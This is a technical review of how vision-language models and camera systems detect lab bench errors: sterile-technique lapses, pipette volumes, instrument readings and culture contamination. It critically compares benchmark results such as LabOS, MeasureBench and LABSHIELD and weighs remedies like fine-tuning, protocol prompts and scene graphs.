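Container mix-ups leave more visible evidence because containers often carry labels. In hospital drug preparation, a wearable camera system detected swapped vials with 99.6% sensitivity and a 1.2% false-alarm rate, according to Inside Precision Medicine. UW Medicine's *Wearable cameras allow AI to detect medication errors* reports that the Toyota Research Institute built and tested the system. Laboratory tubes are often smaller than drug vials and may have only a few handwritten characters on the lid. A laboratory might come closer to this result if it used large printed labels and had workers hold each tube up to the camera.

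### Why sterile technique is harder to judge

In many breaches of sterile technique, two things come too close together for a moment, such as a pipette tip and the outside of a bottle neck. Frame sampling can easily miss that moment, and later frames won't show it.

Even a perfectly timed frame may not show whether the tip touched the bottle, because a single camera flattens depth. A visible gap rules out contact at that moment, but when the two overlap in the image, the tip may be touching the bottle or may be several centimetres in front of it. A model that treats every overlap as a touch will raise many false alarms, and one that flags only unambiguous contact will miss real breaches. The experts who label the videos have the same difficulty, which is one reason to stage the errors.

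An arm passing over an open dish raises a similar problem on a larger scale. A side camera may not show whether the sleeve was above the dish or in front of it. An overhead camera can show that the sleeve passed over the dish but gives little idea of how high it was.

Other breaches are easier to detect because they are skipped steps. In sterile drug preparation, workers disinfect their gloves at least every 30 minutes and whenever their hands have left the hood, according to Wolters Kluwer (2026). A cell culture laboratory may have a similar rule. A model could check it by detecting when the hands leave the hood and whether the worker wipes or sprays the gloves before the hands return. These are large movements that last seconds, so one frame a second may be enough. The main risk is that the model reports a breach when the worker has disinfected the gloves off camera.

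There seems to be no published figure for how often a model catches a breach of sterile technique by a person at a laboratory bench. Skowronek and colleagues don't report sterile breaches separately, and Cong and colleagues give one score for all errors. Cong and colleagues also write that LabOS could flag lapses in sterile technique during a live gene-editing experiment, but they don't report how many lapses occurred, how many the system missed or how often it gave a false warning. Their account therefore shows only that such a warning is possible.

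Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* also describes LabOS reminding workers to keep a surface sterile. The software can give such a reminder at a set step in the protocol, without the model having seen anything. Kourosh Darvish, a University of Toronto scientist who wasn't involved in LabOS, told the magazine that shared standards and validation will be critical as AI takes a more active part in experiments.

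### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have tested cameras on related problems, usually with larger movements. The software in *Egosurg* (2025) combines video from cameras around an operating room into a three-dimensional scene that people can replay from viewpoints where no camera stood. In a simulated breach, a participant's arm touched the boundary of the sterile field, the area that staff keep free of microbes. Such contact could be hidden or unclear in the original camera views, but the reconstructed views showed it from several angles.

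This is one staged case, and the software supplies images for people to judge instead of detecting the breach itself. The rebuilt images are also rough, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 17.8 decibels when compared with real recordings from a hand-held camera, or a typical error of about 13% of the full brightness range in each pixel. That may be good enough to show where an arm is, but it could easily blur out a one-millimetre gap between a tip and a bottle.

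*Exploring AI-assisted cameras to assess use of contact precautions* describes a system that detects hospital staff entering a zone around a patient's bed. In an intensive care room, it had a sensitivity of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. An early version with one camera missed many entries near the head of the bed, but revised software raised its sensitivity to 94% in a simulation room. A laboratory could try the same approach by marking out a zone above an open dish and warning when a sleeve enters it, but the zone would be far smaller and would have to move with the dish.

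Companies already sell such monitoring to hospital pharmacies. MedTech Spectrum's *Germfree and Nuvai integrate AI aseptic monitoring into Smarthood IV compounding platform* describes software that detects lapses in aseptic technique while technicians prepare intravenous drugs, and shows each technician their own lapses on a dashboard. A product announcement is weak evidence that the software is accurate, but the setting is similar to cell culture because technicians work with gloved hands in a hood.

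Such systems can transfer badly from one person to another, and hand washing in hospitals is one example. The review *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings* cites 95% accuracy for a camera system tuned to particular intensive care staff. Accuracy could fall to 56% for a system meant to work for anyone, because people's hands and washing habits differ. Laboratory workers also differ in how they wipe a bottle or hold a lid, so a test of laboratory technique needs people the model has never seen. Cong and colleagues divided LabSuperVision by operator for this reason, but their published scores don't show how much results vary between workers.

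## Reading volumes, liquid levels and signs of contamination

One sharp image can be enough to judge a dial setting, a liquid level or the cloudiness of a flask, because each is visible at a single moment. For these judgments, the size of the object in the frame usually matters more than the number of frames.

### Three ways to arrive at a volume

If a model reports that a worker added 500 microlitres of medium, it may have read the number on the pipette, judged the amount of liquid in the tip or dish, or taken the figure from the protocol. Taking the figure from the protocol is inference rather than perception, and it hides any mistake the worker made. Models can infer quantities quite well. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right option on 52.4% of ExpVid's quantity questions without any video.

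The pipette's display shows the volume the worker set, while the liquid level in the tip shows the volume drawn up. If a worker sets 500 microlitres but releases the plunger from the second stop, the display is correct but the tip is overfull. If a worker sets 550 by mistake and then pipettes perfectly, the tip is also overfull, and only the display shows why. A system therefore needs both readings to explain the error.

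### How many pixels one microlitre fills

A pipette tip 1.5 mm wide inside has a cross-section of π × 0.75², or about 1.77 square millimetres, so one microlitre (one cubic millimetre) fills about 0.57 mm of its length. If an image 1,920 pixels wide covers 60 cm of bench, that length spans about 1.8 pixels, at 3.2 pixels per millimetre. If software shrinks the image to 768 pixels wide, it spans about 0.7 pixels. A change that small may slightly alter a pixel's brightness, but a reflection or video compression can easily hide it.

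The table shows how closer framing changes this, and adds the height of a 3 mm digit on a pipette's display.

| Width of bench in the image | 1 µL in the tip, 1,920-pixel image | 1 µL in the tip, 768-pixel image | Display digit, 1,920-pixel image | Display digit, 768-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 1.8 pixels | 0.7 pixels | 10 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 20 cm | 5.4 pixels | 2.2 pixels | 29 pixels | 12 pixels |
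| 6 cm | 18 pixels | 7.2 pixels | 96 pixels | 38 pixels |

Framing the shot ten times closer makes everything ten times longer in the image, but the frame then covers only 6 cm of bench, which fits little more than the tip and part of the hand. Zooming in with software helps less. If the camera recorded 60 cm of bench across 1,920 pixels, cropping the original image avoids the loss from shrinking it, but the microlitre is still only 1.8 pixels long.

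Pipette tips are cones, so the height that a given volume fills also depends on where the liquid's surface is. One microlitre fills about 5 mm of the tip where the inside is 0.5 mm wide, or 16 pixels even in the 60 cm view. It fills only about 0.05 mm where the inside is 5 mm wide, which is practically invisible. Large transfers are easier to check because the errors that matter are larger. Drawing 550 microlitres instead of 500 raises the surface by about 2.5 mm where the inside is 5 mm wide, or 8 pixels in the 60 cm view.

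The same error is much harder to see after the worker has dispensed the medium. In an empty dish 35 mm across, the extra 50 microlitres would add only about 0.05 mm to the depth of the liquid. Seen from the side, that is less than two pixels even in the 6 cm view. The best moment to judge the volume is therefore just after the draw, while the worker waits with the full tip in the air.

### Reading the number on the pipette

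In *Vision-Language Models as Universal Closed-Loop Sensors for Laboratory Instruments*, Joshi, Doloi and colleagues (2026) used a VLM to read a pipette's display and correct its setting. A motor turned the volume dial, and a camera on a 3D-printed mount filmed the digits from a fixed distance. The VLM read the number in each image, and a controller adjusted the dial until the reading matched the target.

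Without the camera, the motor missed its targets by an average of 0.56 microlitres and a maximum of 2.6, across settings from 20 to 100 microlitres. Friction and play in the gears cause such errors, and the motor can't detect them. At a setting of 20 microlitres, an error of 2.6 would be 13%. With the VLM in the loop, the display reached the target at every setting tested, to within the smallest step it can show. This typically took two or three rounds of correction and never more than five.

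The method worked with the same prompt on pipettes from three manufacturers, although each needed its own mount. The camera and mount cost about $20, and a dollar pays for nearly 4,000 readings, so cost is unlikely to stop a laboratory from checking a dial before every transfer.

The display was about as easy to read as possible because the camera setup kept it close, still and uncovered, unlike one in a worker's hand. Joshi and colleagues don't report how often the model misread a single image. Their system can recover from a misreading partway through because it takes another picture after each turn of the dial. A model watching a person would need to compare readings from several frames for similar protection.

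The result also concerns only the displayed volume, which can differ from the volume delivered if the pipette is out of calibration. Joshi and colleagues suggest using the same method to track liquid levels, but they tested it only on displays.

### Scales, dials and the curve of a liquid surface

Models read printed digits much more easily than positions on a scale. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), from the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, introduced MeasureBench, a test that includes 1,272 photographs of 26 types of instrument, such as pressure gauges, rulers, thermometers and measuring cylinders. An answer counts as correct if it has the right unit and falls within a permitted range, such as 240 to 250 millilitres for one vessel of water.

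| Kind of instrument | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, electronic or mechanical | 80.2% | 64.6% | 66.7% |
| Dial with a pointer | 31.5% | 23.5% | 18.3% |
| Straight scale, such as a ruler or cylinder | 21.9% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Combination of these | 3.8% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score of the 18 models, at 30.2%. It named the right unit 96.2% of the time, so it usually identified what the instrument measured but got the number wrong. Typical errors were choosing a neighbouring mark and misjudging the pointer's position. Giving models time to reason made little difference, which makes sense if the problem is locating the mark.

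Some answers were based on common patterns rather than the image. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of the real clock photographs, probably because clocks in advertisements usually show that time.

Newer models do far better on similar tasks. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports how often Google's models correctly read industrial instruments, including pressure gauges, level indicators and sight glasses (windows that show the liquid inside a tank or pipe). The older Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 succeeded 23% of the time, Gemini 3.0 Flash 67%, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, released in April 2026, 86%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 reached 93% when it could zoom in and run code to work out proportions.

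These percentages come from different images than those in MeasureBench, and Google didn't say in its announcement how close a reading had to be to count as correct, so the rise from 30.2% to 93% doesn't directly measure progress. But the improvement from 23% to 86% on Google's own test is large enough that the 2025 scores are a poor guide to current models. Reading a sight glass is also fairly similar to reading a liquid level in a vessel, because the model has to estimate how full the glass is and allow for the camera's angle.

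Google extended the skill in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model also reads rulers, straight scales, digital displays and liquid thermometers. It can also find the frame when something important happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee into a cup. It was right 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That may be accurate enough to find a pause after a draw, though a one-second pause is barely longer than the average error.

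Models often measure more accurately by writing code than by judging by eye. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro only sometimes measured distances accurately in physics olympiad exam figures when it relied on its own vision. It usually did better when it wrote a program to locate objects and count pixels. But when a point lay exactly on a grid line, the model could read the intended value directly, while the program might add an error of about 1%. To measure the liquid in a pipette tip, such a program would also need to find the liquid's edge, which is harder in clear plastic than on a printed figure.

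Liquid in a narrow vessel has a curved surface, called a meniscus. Water climbs the walls of a glass cylinder, so the worker reads the scale at the lowest point of the curve, with their eyes at the same height. A camera above that height introduces an error. If the camera points down at 10 degrees towards a cylinder 30 mm wide inside, the middle of the surface appears to line up with a mark about 2.6 mm too high. That adds nearly 1.9 millilitres to the reading, even if the model correctly identifies the mark that lines up with the surface in the image. Camera glasses usually point down at the bench, so the worker would need to raise the vessel to eye level.

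No one seems to have published a score for how well a VLM reads the meniscus in a hand-held pipette tip, in video or still images. The closest tests are MeasureBench's, which involves reading cylinders, and Google's, which involves reading sight glasses. Many tips have no scale, so a model would also need to know the tip's shape to convert a liquid level into a volume.

### Liquid levels that are still moving

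Reading an instrument is much harder for models while the value is changing. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) filmed a dial, a straight scale and a Vernier gauge, which uses two sliding scales for finer readings. A machine moved each one at a known speed, and a clock in the image showed the time. In the 54 videos, the reading rose steadily, fell steadily, or rose and then fell once.

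The models received five frames a second and had to give a series of readings. To pass, a model needed an average error of no more than 5% of the measuring range and a correlation of at least 0.95 between its readings and the real ones. GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash failed in every configuration. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed only on the straight scale, when the gauge was steadily opening or closing.

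All four models read the clock almost perfectly, so problems with reading it don't explain these failures. In one dial video, all four also gave the correct value before the pointer moved, but three of them then failed to track it as it moved. A common error was to repeat the same reading for several frames and then jump to a new one, even though the pointer was in a different place in every frame.

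In ten runs of one configuration, Gemini 3 Flash had an average error of about 14% of the range. On a 1,000-microlitre pipette, that would be 140 microlitres. A laboratory can avoid much of this problem by having the software choose a frame after the liquid has stopped, because the protocol already tells the worker to pause. But how fast liquid enters the tip affects whether air gets in, and software can only assess that speed while the liquid is moving.

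### Clear liquid in clear vessels

Glass and clear plastic show whatever is behind them, so a vessel may look like little more than two bright edges. A clear liquid inside adds a faint line at its surface. Culture medium is often easier to see than water because many recipes include a red dye.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise hazards in a chemistry laboratory. A robot photographed a workbench, a sink and a fume hood with cameras on its head, torso and wrists. The 1,439 multiple-choice questions covered 164 tasks and had four options each, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

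| Model | Recognising objects | Recognising states |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% | 72.4% |
| o3 | 76.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 64.1% |

To answer a question about a state, a model might have to identify which bottle has a loose cap. All five models scored lower on states than on objects, although the state score is probably based on only about 170 questions. Across all the perception questions, which also covered symbols and positions, trained people scored 88.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 69.3%.

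Sun and colleagues conclude that models neglect transparent objects. They base this on attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives to each part of an image as it forms an answer. The maps showed strong attention to opaque, high-contrast objects and weak or patchy attention to glassware. This evidence is indirect, because a model may identify a bottle from its cap or label while giving little weight to the glass. A separate score for transparent vessels would settle the question, but the study does not include one.

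By contrast, *From Sensing to Reasoning*, a 2025 test of models as assistants in automated laboratories, reports that OpenAI's GPT models accurately detected transparent vessels and counted objects, although no model exceeded 80% overall once the questions involved protocols and safety rules. The two results may be compatible, because detecting a beaker is easier than seeing whether it is cracked or locating the liquid level, which a volume check requires.

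Higher resolution and closer cameras both helped in LABSHIELD. When Sun and colleagues raised the image size from 300 by 300 to 700 by 700 pixels, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 became better at recognising glassware and hazard symbols. The wrist cameras recorded 640 by 360 pixels, against 1,280 by 720 for the head camera, but their close views were more useful for judging fine details of a hazard. This is consistent with the fact that halving the number of pixels across an image loses less detail than tripling the camera's distance.

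### Signs of a contaminated culture

An ordinary photograph or video can show four signs of contamination: cloudy medium, an unexpected colour, mould, and colonies on a plate that don't belong there. Other signs need a microscope or a laboratory test. The times below are rough because they depend on the microbe, the temperature and any antibiotics in the medium.

| Sign | What shows it | When it usually appears |
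|---|---|---|
| Cloudy medium | An ordinary image of the flask | Within hours to a couple of days |
| Unexpected colour, such as red medium turning yellow | An ordinary image in steady light | Within a day or more |
| Mould | An ordinary image once a tuft has formed, a microscope before that | After several days |
| Foreign colonies on a plate of agar, a growth jelly | A close, sharp image | Overnight to several days |
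| Bacteria or yeast among the cells | A microscope | Before the medium turns cloudy |
| Mycoplasma, a group of very small bacteria | A laboratory test, such as PCR | The medium usually stays clear |

Medium can still look clear for hours after a lapse in sterile technique. Suppose ten bacteria fall into 10 millilitres of medium, or one per millilitre, and their number doubles every 30 minutes. If the medium starts to look cloudy at about 10 million bacteria per millilitre, reaching that point takes a little over 23 doublings, or nearly 12 hours. An assistant that photographs the flask each morning could catch the cloudiness.

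Colour is a less certain sign of contamination than cloudiness. The dye in the medium turns yellow as the medium becomes acidic, and either bacteria or a crowded but healthy culture can make it acidic. Cameras also adjust colours automatically, so the same flask may look different under another lamp. Photographing the flask next to an uncontaminated one would make the comparison fairer.

No published test seems to measure whether a VLM notices any of these signs in video of bench work. The available tests use microscope images or photographs of agar plates, and most were designed to measure something else.

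*BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) includes one question about a possibly contaminated culture in a set of ten questions about experimental images. The picture comes from a phase-contrast microscope, which makes transparent cells visible. Many of the cells are round or partly detached, with dark clumps between them. The correct answer is that the culture shows stress or possible contamination and shouldn't go into a production run.

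The best models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small Qwen 3.5-9B, answered eight of the ten questions correctly. With so few questions, the 95% interval for a score of 80% runs from about 44% to 97%, and Ye and colleagues give no separate result for the question about the culture. Its wrong options described the culture as ideal, sparse but healthy, or missing. These were quite easy to rule out, so a model could answer correctly without being able to tell contamination from stress.

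General models have done badly at locating individual cells. *In-Context Adaptation of VLMs for Few-Shot Cell Detection in Optical Microscopy* (2025) tested whether models could draw a box around each cell from a text instruction alone, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning scored 0.06 out of 1. The measure requires accurate boxes, so a model could score badly and still recognise that an image contains cells. Even so, the low score suggests that a 2025 model would struggle to point out a few bacteria among the cells.

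Agar plates are closer to what a bench camera could film, because people can count the colonies without a microscope. *Beyond Human Performance* (Mandal, Rachidi and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on 1,152 photographs of plates from the drug company GSK, where colony counts help staff check vaccine production for unwanted microbes. GPT-4o's count matched the reference for 69% of the photographs, while four other models' counts matched for 26% to 28%.

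The GPT-4o figure may be wrong, because the paper lists 800 matches and 573 mismatches, which add up to 1,373, well above the number of photographs. If the mismatch count is correct, GPT-4o was right only about half the time. Either way, the study doesn't show how current models would do, because GPT-4o dates from 2024.

Mandal and colleagues also asked the models to sort 451 plate photographs into usable and unusable. GPT-4o recognised 95% of the usable plates, but the results table implies that it also accepted 30% of the unusable ones. The text describes the 30% as good plates that the model rejected. This difference matters for a contamination check because a rejected plate has to be checked again, while accepting an unusable plate can lead to a wrong count.

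Agar plates look very different from the everyday photographs that general models mostly learn from. *Colony Grounded SAM2* (2026) gives this as the reason Grounding DINO, a general object detector, performed poorly on colonies without further training. GSK's system therefore uses GPT-4o only to check the counts from a detector trained on plate photographs. If the two agree to within 5%, the system records a count automatically. If they don't, it sends the plate to a person. According to Mandal and colleagues, people now have to check only 15% of the plates.

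## What specialised training, protocol text and markers add

A model can miss a mistake at the bench for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Why the model misses the mistake | Example in the medium transfer | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It receives the evidence but doesn't use it | The frames show a used tip entering the bottle, and the model calls the transfer correct | Training on laboratory video |
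| It doesn't know what is correct at this moment | An open dish is fine during dispensing but not afterwards | Protocol text and the current step |
| It confuses objects that look alike | Two bottles hold clear liquids | Object lists or coded labels |
| It misreads how objects relate to each other | A lid lies beside the dish instead of on it | A scene graph, which lists objects, their states and their relations |
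| The footage doesn't contain the evidence | Fingers cover the tip | Another camera or a sensor |

### How LabOS-VLM learned from laboratory video

After general models did badly on LabSuperVision, Cong and colleagues trained their own model, LabOS-VLM. They started from Alibaba's downloadable Qwen-VL models and trained them further on videos from FineBio, JoVE and LabSuperVision. The largest version has 235 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

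The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. The model receives a video with an expert's text, such as a list of the steps, and training adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to produce that text. Cong and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, a typical LoRA setting trains 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

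The second stage was reinforcement learning with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a set of rules scores each one. In the standard method, training then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four reports on a clip of a reused tip, and the rules give them 2, 5, 5 and 8 points. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.1, so the best report has an advantage of +1.4 and the worst −1.4. Training makes reports like the best one more likely and reports like the worst one less likely, while the two average reports have no effect.

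Cong and colleagues' rules reward accurate procedure, safety compliance and detail. This training stage mainly strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives. If none of the four reports mentions the reused tip, comparing them does not train the model to report it. Rewarding detail is also risky because a model can add detail by describing steps that usually happen, even if the video doesn't show them.

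### What the 90% figure could mean

Cong and colleagues report that the 235-billion-parameter version detected errors with more than 90% accuracy on data it hadn't seen in training. It beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on every measure they used. They revised the paper in December 2025, and those three models came out that year.

The training set was 80% of the data, with 10% for validation and 10% for the final test. Ten per cent of LabSuperVision's 242 videos is about 24. If the collection's 36 errors are spread evenly, the test contains three or four of them, and a model that never reports an error would be right about 85% of the time. A model that got 22 of the 24 videos right would score 92%, but that is only one or two more correct videos. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from about 73% to 99%.

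Cong and colleagues report in their supplement that half the videos in the collection contain errors. If the test videos had the same share, the result would be much stronger, because a model that never reported an error would score only 50%. Cutting the videos into clips would increase the number of test items, but clips from one recording share the same worker, bench and lighting, so they add less evidence than the same number of separate recordings would.

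The 90% figure is also on a different scale from the earlier results, in which experts scored the general models from 0 to 5. The paper doesn't explain how those scores relate to a percentage. "Accuracy" could mean the share of videos judged correctly, or an average score of 4.5 out of 5. A figure caption calls the measure an "error-detection rate", which could also mean sensitivity. A model with 90% sensitivity might still raise too many false alarms to be useful.

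How well the test results apply to new laboratories depends on how Cong and colleagues divided the data. They split LabSuperVision by operator, but only seven people made the recordings, so a tenth of the videos can hardly represent more than one or two of them. The paper doesn't describe splitting the data by room or protocol. The public data include repeated runs of the same protocol and, according to the *LSV* page, two views of some experiments. If one view of an experiment was in the training set and the other in the test set, the model would have trained on the same event it was tested on.

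Cong and colleagues also tested the trained model on videos of people delivering gene-editing material to cells. It distinguished correct runs from incorrect ones and identified two kinds of mistake. The model can therefore probably recognise some staged errors, but two kinds are too few to estimate how many it would miss.

Balanced accuracy would be a fairer score. It averages a model's accuracy on faulty clips and its accuracy on correct clips, so a model that never reports an error scores 50%, whatever the mix of clips. The newer public version of LabSuperVision calculates balanced accuracy automatically.

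The public 7-billion-parameter model would also allow a cleaner test. Cong Lab says its training data came from FineBio and JoVE, so all of LabSuperVision should be new to it. It differs from the 235-billion-parameter model in more than size, because its listed training includes only the supervised stage. Cong Lab also warns that the smaller model will be less reliable with prompts unlike those in its training, so a laboratory that writes its own questions may get worse results than on the benchmark.

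### How much training carries over to a new scene

The best measurements of this come from simulated robots. *LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) generated more than 20,000 recordings of robots doing chemistry tasks such as pouring and stirring. The software introduced failures by shifting the arm, changing an object's friction, or skipping or swapping steps. It also produced a successful run under the same conditions, so that a model couldn't recognise failures from the background.

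Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on these recordings and tested on familiar and unfamiliar scenes. It had to detect whether something had gone wrong and identify the frame where it happened.

| Test scenes | Detects failure, before training | Detects failure, after | Finds the frame, before training | Finds the frame, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 59.5% | 90.8% | 5.6% | 77.2% |
| New backgrounds | 68.3% | 85.6% | 4.4% | 74.4% |
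| New objects | 64.9% | 79.2% | 5.3% | 60.2% |
| New objects and backgrounds | 62.8% | 71.0% | 4.8% | 41.4% |

The gain in detection fell from 31 points in familiar scenes to 8 when both the objects and the background were new. GPT-5.4, without special training, scored 52.3% in familiar scenes, so training helped a small model far more than general ability helped a large one. But a laboratory that uses a trained model with different pipettes in a different room should expect results closer to those for new objects and backgrounds.

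Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of the model needed training. When they kept the vision encoder and its link to the language model frozen during training, the model found the right frame 60.2% of the time in familiar scenes. Training those parts too raised this to 77.2%. About three-quarters of the improvement came without changing how the model encodes images. The language model may have learned to use visual information it had not used before, or it may have learned when simulated failures usually happen.

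This matters for Cong Lab's public model, whose vision encoder also stayed frozen during training. Such a model can learn to use the encoder's output better, but it can't recover details that the encoder discards, such as a faint liquid edge. Training the encoder on laboratory footage, as Tacit's developers did, addresses that problem more directly.

Wang and colleagues also printed a number on each frame. Removing the numbers lowered the score for finding the right frame by 6.6 points. Labelling frames would be easy to try with video of people, because it only requires software to write the time on each image.

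### Telling the model what to check

Adding protocol text takes almost no work compared with training a model. In *A VLM-based Method for Visual Anomaly Detection in Robotic Scientific Laboratories*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much different kinds of text help. They used cameras on robot arms to photograph an automated silicone preparation, covering 15 stages and 20 checkpoints. Half of the 1,001 images show something wrong, such as a missing container.

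The same image can be normal at one stage of a procedure and show an error at another. A test tube should be in its rack before the robot collects it, but not when the robot should be pouring from it. Lin and colleagues therefore gave two models four prompts, each adding one piece of information to the previous one.

| Information added to the prompt | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: false alarm | GPT-4o: missed | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: correct | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: false alarm | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: missed |
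|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background of the experiment | 41.6% | 25.7% | 32.7% | 41.6% | 38.6% | 19.8% |
| Current stage | 50.5% | 27.7% | 20.8% | 49.5% | 23.8% | 26.7% |
| What to check | 67.3% | 27.7% | 5.0% | 57.4% | 19.8% | 22.8% |
| What normal and abnormal look like | 79.2% | 16.8% | 3.0% | 61.4% | 35.6% | 3.0% |

GPT-4o improved at every level. Telling it what to check helped most, cutting missed problems from 20.8% to 5.0% without adding false alarms. With only the experiment's background, both models did worse than chance.

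Qwen's last gain in accuracy, from the description of normal and abnormal states, was only four points. Missed problems fell from 22.8% to 3.0%, but false alarms rose from 19.8% to 35.6%, because the model had mostly become more likely to report a problem.

The reported percentages also understate how often the models raised false alarms. Lin and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as a share of normal images, but each model's figures for a given prompt add up to 100% when a few "unsure" answers are included, so they must be shares of all images. If half the test images were normal, GPT-4o raised a false alarm on about a third of the normal images even with the fullest prompt, and Qwen did so on about 71%. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 101 images, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

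Both models are old, and noticing a missing bottle in a still photograph is much easier than judging a hand movement. But the ranking of the prompts by how much they helped is still useful for bench work. "The worker is transferring medium" names the stage, while "check whether the worker fitted a new tip before returning to the bottle" tells the model what to look for. Most written protocols name the stage but rely on the reader's training to know what to check.

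### Finding the current step first

Lin and colleagues gave the models the stage shown, but a system in a working laboratory has to identify it from camera footage. In *A Multimodal Framework Integrating Procedural Texts and Visual Perception*, Xu and Zhao (2026) built a system that identifies the step and then looks up its safety rules.

The system cuts a video into one-second clips, and a small video classifier assigns each clip to one of 77 steps. The system then compares the sequence of steps with the available protocols to find the most likely experiment, and joins neighbouring clips with the same label into segments. For each segment, it retrieves a safety sheet listing the required clothing, forbidden actions and equipment. Qwen3-VL first checks which equipment is visible and how people are using it. In a second request, it combines these observations with the video and the rules,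 and lists any safety problems.

An expert judged the reports on 80 segments of molecular biology work. Each problem on the expert's list earned 1 point if the system covered it fully, half a point if it covered it partly and 0 if it missed it. The expert scored any additional problems that the system reported in the same way, so false reports lowered the average. The mean score was 0.643 with the rules and the equipment check, and 0.435 when Qwen3-VL had only the video. The number of segments in which the system missed all or part of at least one problem fell from 52 to 27.

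The safety sheet helped the model find more problems in a segment where a worker pipettes DNA into small tubes. With only the video, the model noticed missing protective clothing and goggles and added a general warning about standing too close. With the sheet, it also reported unlabelled tubes and tubes left open on the bench. It missed someone briefly using a phone in both cases, probably because the phone appeared in only a few frames.

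Xu and Zhao added the rules and the equipment check together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The whole system also depends on identifying the right step, because a wrong label can retrieve the wrong rules. The classifier was right on 89.5% of test segments, which lasted from a few seconds to tens of seconds. In use, it classifies one second of video at a time, so its accuracy may be lower. The correct step was among its top three predictions in 97.3% of test segments, and Xu and Zhao suggest considering several candidates when the choice is close.

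### When the protocol supplies the answer

Protocol text can also lead a model to report what should have happened. If workers change the tip correctly 98% of the time, a model that is given the step "change the tip" and always reports that it was done correctly will be right 98% of the time without using the video, but it will miss every error. Training can reinforce this tendency if most of the videos show correct work, as JoVE films do.

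The prompts for LabOS-VLM give the model even more information. An example from Cong Lab lists the whole protocol, the completed steps and the current step, step 3, followed by the question of which step the video shows. A model that repeated the current step from the prompt would often be right, because a step usually lasts longer than one short segment. This information is useful to a real assistant, but a high score on such questions means little without a text-only baseline.

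Even accurate text can distract a model with irrelevant details. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the model correctly approved a capped tube when told what to check. When also given the description of normal and abnormal states, it took the tube's orange cap as a sign that the tube wasn't empty and reported a problem.

A laboratory could reduce the risk by using two requests. It would first ask the model to find the moment when the worker changes the tip. It would then send only the frames around that moment, without the protocol, and ask what the hands are doing. If the second answer doesn't mention a tip change, the software could mark the step as unconfirmed. This would catch some invented steps, although the model might still guess a tip change from the objects in view.

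### Object lists and coded labels

A model can also make mistakes because it misidentifies objects. According to the description of the LabOS collection of labelled equipment images, general vision models struggle with laboratory objects partly because racks have dozens of nearly identical holes, clear tubes have faint edges, and some tasks require separating small parts of one object, such as a tube and its top.

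The simplest remedy is to give the model a list of the objects and their positions. In the CREOLab tests of improvised techniques, a correct list raised GPT-5's score by about 8 points on an uncluttered bench and 5 points on the most cluttered one. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 12 and 13 points. The models graded themselves, so these gains are only a rough guide. Someone also has to write the list and update it whenever objects move.

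Coded labels can automate this. BioVL-QR, a 2024 collection of first-person videos of biochemistry experiments, uses Micro QR codes (small square barcodes) to identify equipment and containers. Blur or the worker's hands can make a code unreadable, so the researchers combined the code reader with software that detects which object a hand is holding.

Labels need many pixels too. A common type of Micro QR code has 15 squares along each side. If the code is 5 mm wide, each square covers about one pixel when an image 1,920 pixels wide spans 60 cm of bench, and about three when it spans 20 cm. A code reader generally needs at least two or three, so the wide view would probably fail. Shrinking the closer view to 768 pixels wide would leave little more than one pixel per square. The software should therefore read the codes from the original video and pass the names to the VLM as text.

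Codes would help most with mistakes about identity, such as drawing from the wrong bottle. They would also help software record which containers a tip has entered. But a pipette tip is too small and disposable to carry a practical code, so the software would still have to detect from the video when the worker changes it. A code on a bottle also wouldn't show whether the tip touched the bottle's neck.

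### Scene graphs

Unlike a list, a scene graph records how objects relate. For the medium transfer, it might contain "dish: open", "lid: on bench" and "tip: inside bottle". *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scene graphs help models find hazards such as a chemical spill or missing eye protection.

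Photographing real hazards is dangerous, so the researchers used GPT-5 to turn written scenarios into scene graphs and an image generator to turn the graphs into 1,207 pictures. The table gives F1 scores for five of the seven models tested. The graphs supplied in this comparison list objects, states and relations, but not explicit hazard labels such as "flammable".

| Model | Image only | Image, and the model writes its own graph first | Image and correct graph | Correct graph only |
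|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
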